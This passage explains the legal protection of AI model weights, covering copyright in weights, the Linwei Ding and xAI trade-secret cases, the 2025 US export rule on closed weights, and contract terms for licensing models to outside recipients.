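Supporters of copyright in weights compare them to compiled software. Copyright covers the machine code that a compiler produces from a programmer's text, even though no human writes it. US law defines a computer program as statements or instructions used "directly or indirectly" in a computer to bring about a result, and weights arguably fit that definition. Developers also make many choices, such as which data to include and when to stop training.

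The argument against copyright in the weights seems stronger. A compiler translates something a person has already expressed, whereas training searches for weights that reduce the model's errors, and no developer chooses the individual weights. The US Supreme Court also held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about telephone directories, that hard work alone is not enough for copyright. A developer might own copyright in an original selection of training texts, but that selection is not visible in the weights.

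Recent American decisions make it harder to argue that copyright protects model weights. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that AI-generated material is protected only to the extent that a human determined its expressive elements, and that prompts alone are not enough. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025 that an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026. Neither decision was about weights, and a developer controls training more closely than a user controls a picture by typing a prompt. But identifying human expression in the result is much the same problem.

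Courts have said more about whether weights infringe other people's copyright. In November 2025 a Munich court held, in a case brought by the music rights society GEMA, that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized. A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures, because they did not store any. Under the Munich reasoning, a company that fine-tunes a model on manuals it wrote could claim that a stolen copy of the weights contains copies of any passages the model memorized. This would not give the company copyright in the rest of the model.

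Copyright also affects how much legal protection encryption provides. US law forbids bypassing a technical lock on a copyrighted work, but not a lock on uncopyrightable numbers. The ban may still apply if the same lock also protects the app's program code, which is copyrighted.

A takedown notice can work without a court deciding whether copyright protects model weights. Websites have a strong incentive to remove material quickly after a copyright complaint, as GitHub did when Meta complained about llama-dl. If the user formally objects, however, the website can restore the material unless the complainant sues within about two weeks. In that lawsuit, the complainant would have to defend its claim to own copyright in the weights.

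### Linwei Ding and the xAI cases

The best-known criminal case about stolen AI technology involved documents about computing infrastructure, not model weights. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the pages covered Google's custom AI chips, its GPU systems, a network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, Ding was discussing a job as technology chief of one Chinese company and founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

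In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He let the theft counts stand but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

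Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison, but Ding received a total of 12 months. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

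The case is still relevant to exported models. Ding was allowed to see the information at work, and his crime was taking it for his own purposes. An administrator at a recipient who copies weights to a private account would be doing much the same thing. The criminal and civil statutes define a trade secret in the same way. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the owner had protected the weights, which is harder when the weights were on another company's servers.

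Civil courts can act much faster. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had left for OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's allegation that Li admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, to stealing secrets about its Grok models and trying to conceal the theft. Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary restraining order within a week of the complaint.

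The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) rested on Li's confidentiality agreement. Lin signed it on 2 September, although its title still includes the word "Proposed". It gave Li three business days to hand over his devices, accounts and passwords for a forensic search, return xAI's papers, and list every place where he had kept its information. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed that the information was gone. Lin did not decide whether Li could refuse some of these steps to avoid incriminating himself. The order refers to confidential information and uploaded files but does not specifically mention weights. Because it was a temporary measure, it does not prove that Li stole anything.

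xAI did much worse against OpenAI itself. Its lawsuit was about source code and other confidential information, and it pointed to eight employees who had moved to OpenAI at around the same time. Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* describes a 34-page version that set out what the secrets were and how xAI had protected them. Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, writing that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself", according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). xAI tried again and lost again in June. Asking a new recruit about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, Lin held, and she did not let xAI amend its complaint any further, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported.

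Even with a better complaint, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used the stolen material. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* examines this problem. An idea or a piece of training code may leave no visible trace in a finished model. Stolen weights are easier to identify if the thief keeps using them, because an expert can compare the files, as happened in the B612 case. But the owner may first need enough evidence to persuade a judge to order the other side to hand over its files.

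More such disputes are coming. In October 2026 OpenAI alleged that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product to Apple, which had made nearly identical allegations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

### Export controls on closed weights

Export controls restrict where a company may send a model but do not affect who owns it. A developer can break export law by exporting a model it fully owns, and an export licence gives the foreign recipient no right to copy or resell the weights.

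In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the first American export rule aimed directly at model weights. The rule created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and exempted published weights. Sending the covered weights abroad would generally have required a licence, with exceptions for many companies based in the United States or 18 close allies.

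Few fine-tuned models would have come near the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of the threshold. Fine-tuning it on another billion tokens adds less than a hundredth of a percent to that total. The rule targeted the next generation of models from a handful of laboratories.

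Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and told its officials not to enforce it. The announcement did not itself delete 4E091 from the regulations, so an exporter in late 2026 should still check the current control list before shipping a very large closed model, though it has little reason to plan around the old rule. By December 2026 Amazon could name organizations in Turkey and Brazil that wanted Claude on their premises. Neither country was among the 18 allies, so under the 2025 rule Amazon might have needed a licence or an exception.

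Older restrictions still apply to models of any size. American companies may not deal freely with sanctioned organizations, and some military uses require a licence regardless of the technology. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Ding's start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, together with MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had invested in it, and three related entities. The sanctions punish a theft of trade secrets, but they do not compensate Google or recover its documents.

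### Contract terms for an exported model

Much of the law depends on what the recipient promised, so the agreement needs to be specific, starting with its definition of what is confidential. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology* quotes Li's agreement as covering "software in source or object code, data, programs" among other things. That probably includes weights, but an exporter can avoid a dispute by naming weights, adapters, and any quantized, merged or further-trained version. The duty of secrecy should last as long as the weights are secret. If it ends after three years, as in many standard agreements, the recipient may be free to publish them after that.

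The contract should list particular buildings, accounts or machines as the permitted sites, not "the customer's systems". A recipient should need permission to use a cloud host, and the host should need it too if it rents servers from another company, as Fireworks AI did. Every employee and contractor with access should have signed a similar promise.

An audit clause should let the owner see the access logs at any time and inspect the machines at short notice. If a TEE protects the weights, the inspector should also look for devices attached to the memory. Some recipients, such as weapons laboratories, cannot allow such audits, so the owner has to decide whether it trusts them enough to send the model without one.

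Deletion is difficult to verify. The contract should cover backups, discarded drives and copies held by suppliers, and require a named officer to certify that no copies remain. According to xAI, Li signed a certificate saying he had deleted its information when he had not, so a signature is mainly useful for proving a breach later. An owner that sent the model encrypted can also withdraw the key.

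The parties should decide before delivery whether the recipient may train the model further and who owns the result. If a hospital trains a supplier's model on patient records, the supplier wants its weights back, but the hospital cannot let the records leave. Storing the hospital's changes in a separate adapter resolves most of this conflict, since the hospital can keep the adapter and erase the base model. A ban on further training should mention distillation, because a recipient that distilled the model could otherwise claim that it never touched the original.

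The recipient should have to notify the owner within a fixed time after first suspecting a breach, such as 24 hours, even if it does not yet know what the intruder took. The full details may take weeks to establish, as they did at Hugging Face. The recipient should also have to preserve its logs and help the owner trace the copy.

The liability terms of ordinary software contracts are the least suited to exported models. Many contracts limit damages to one year's fees. If a customer pays $200,000 a year for a model that cost $3 million to make, the owner could lose its whole investment in a leak and recover only $200,000. The owner can ask for a higher limit for breaches of confidentiality or agree on a sum in advance, although courts may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a penalty. It should also check that it could collect damages from the recipient. A small start-up may have no assets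 or insurance, and an American state university may be immune from a federal claim for damages.
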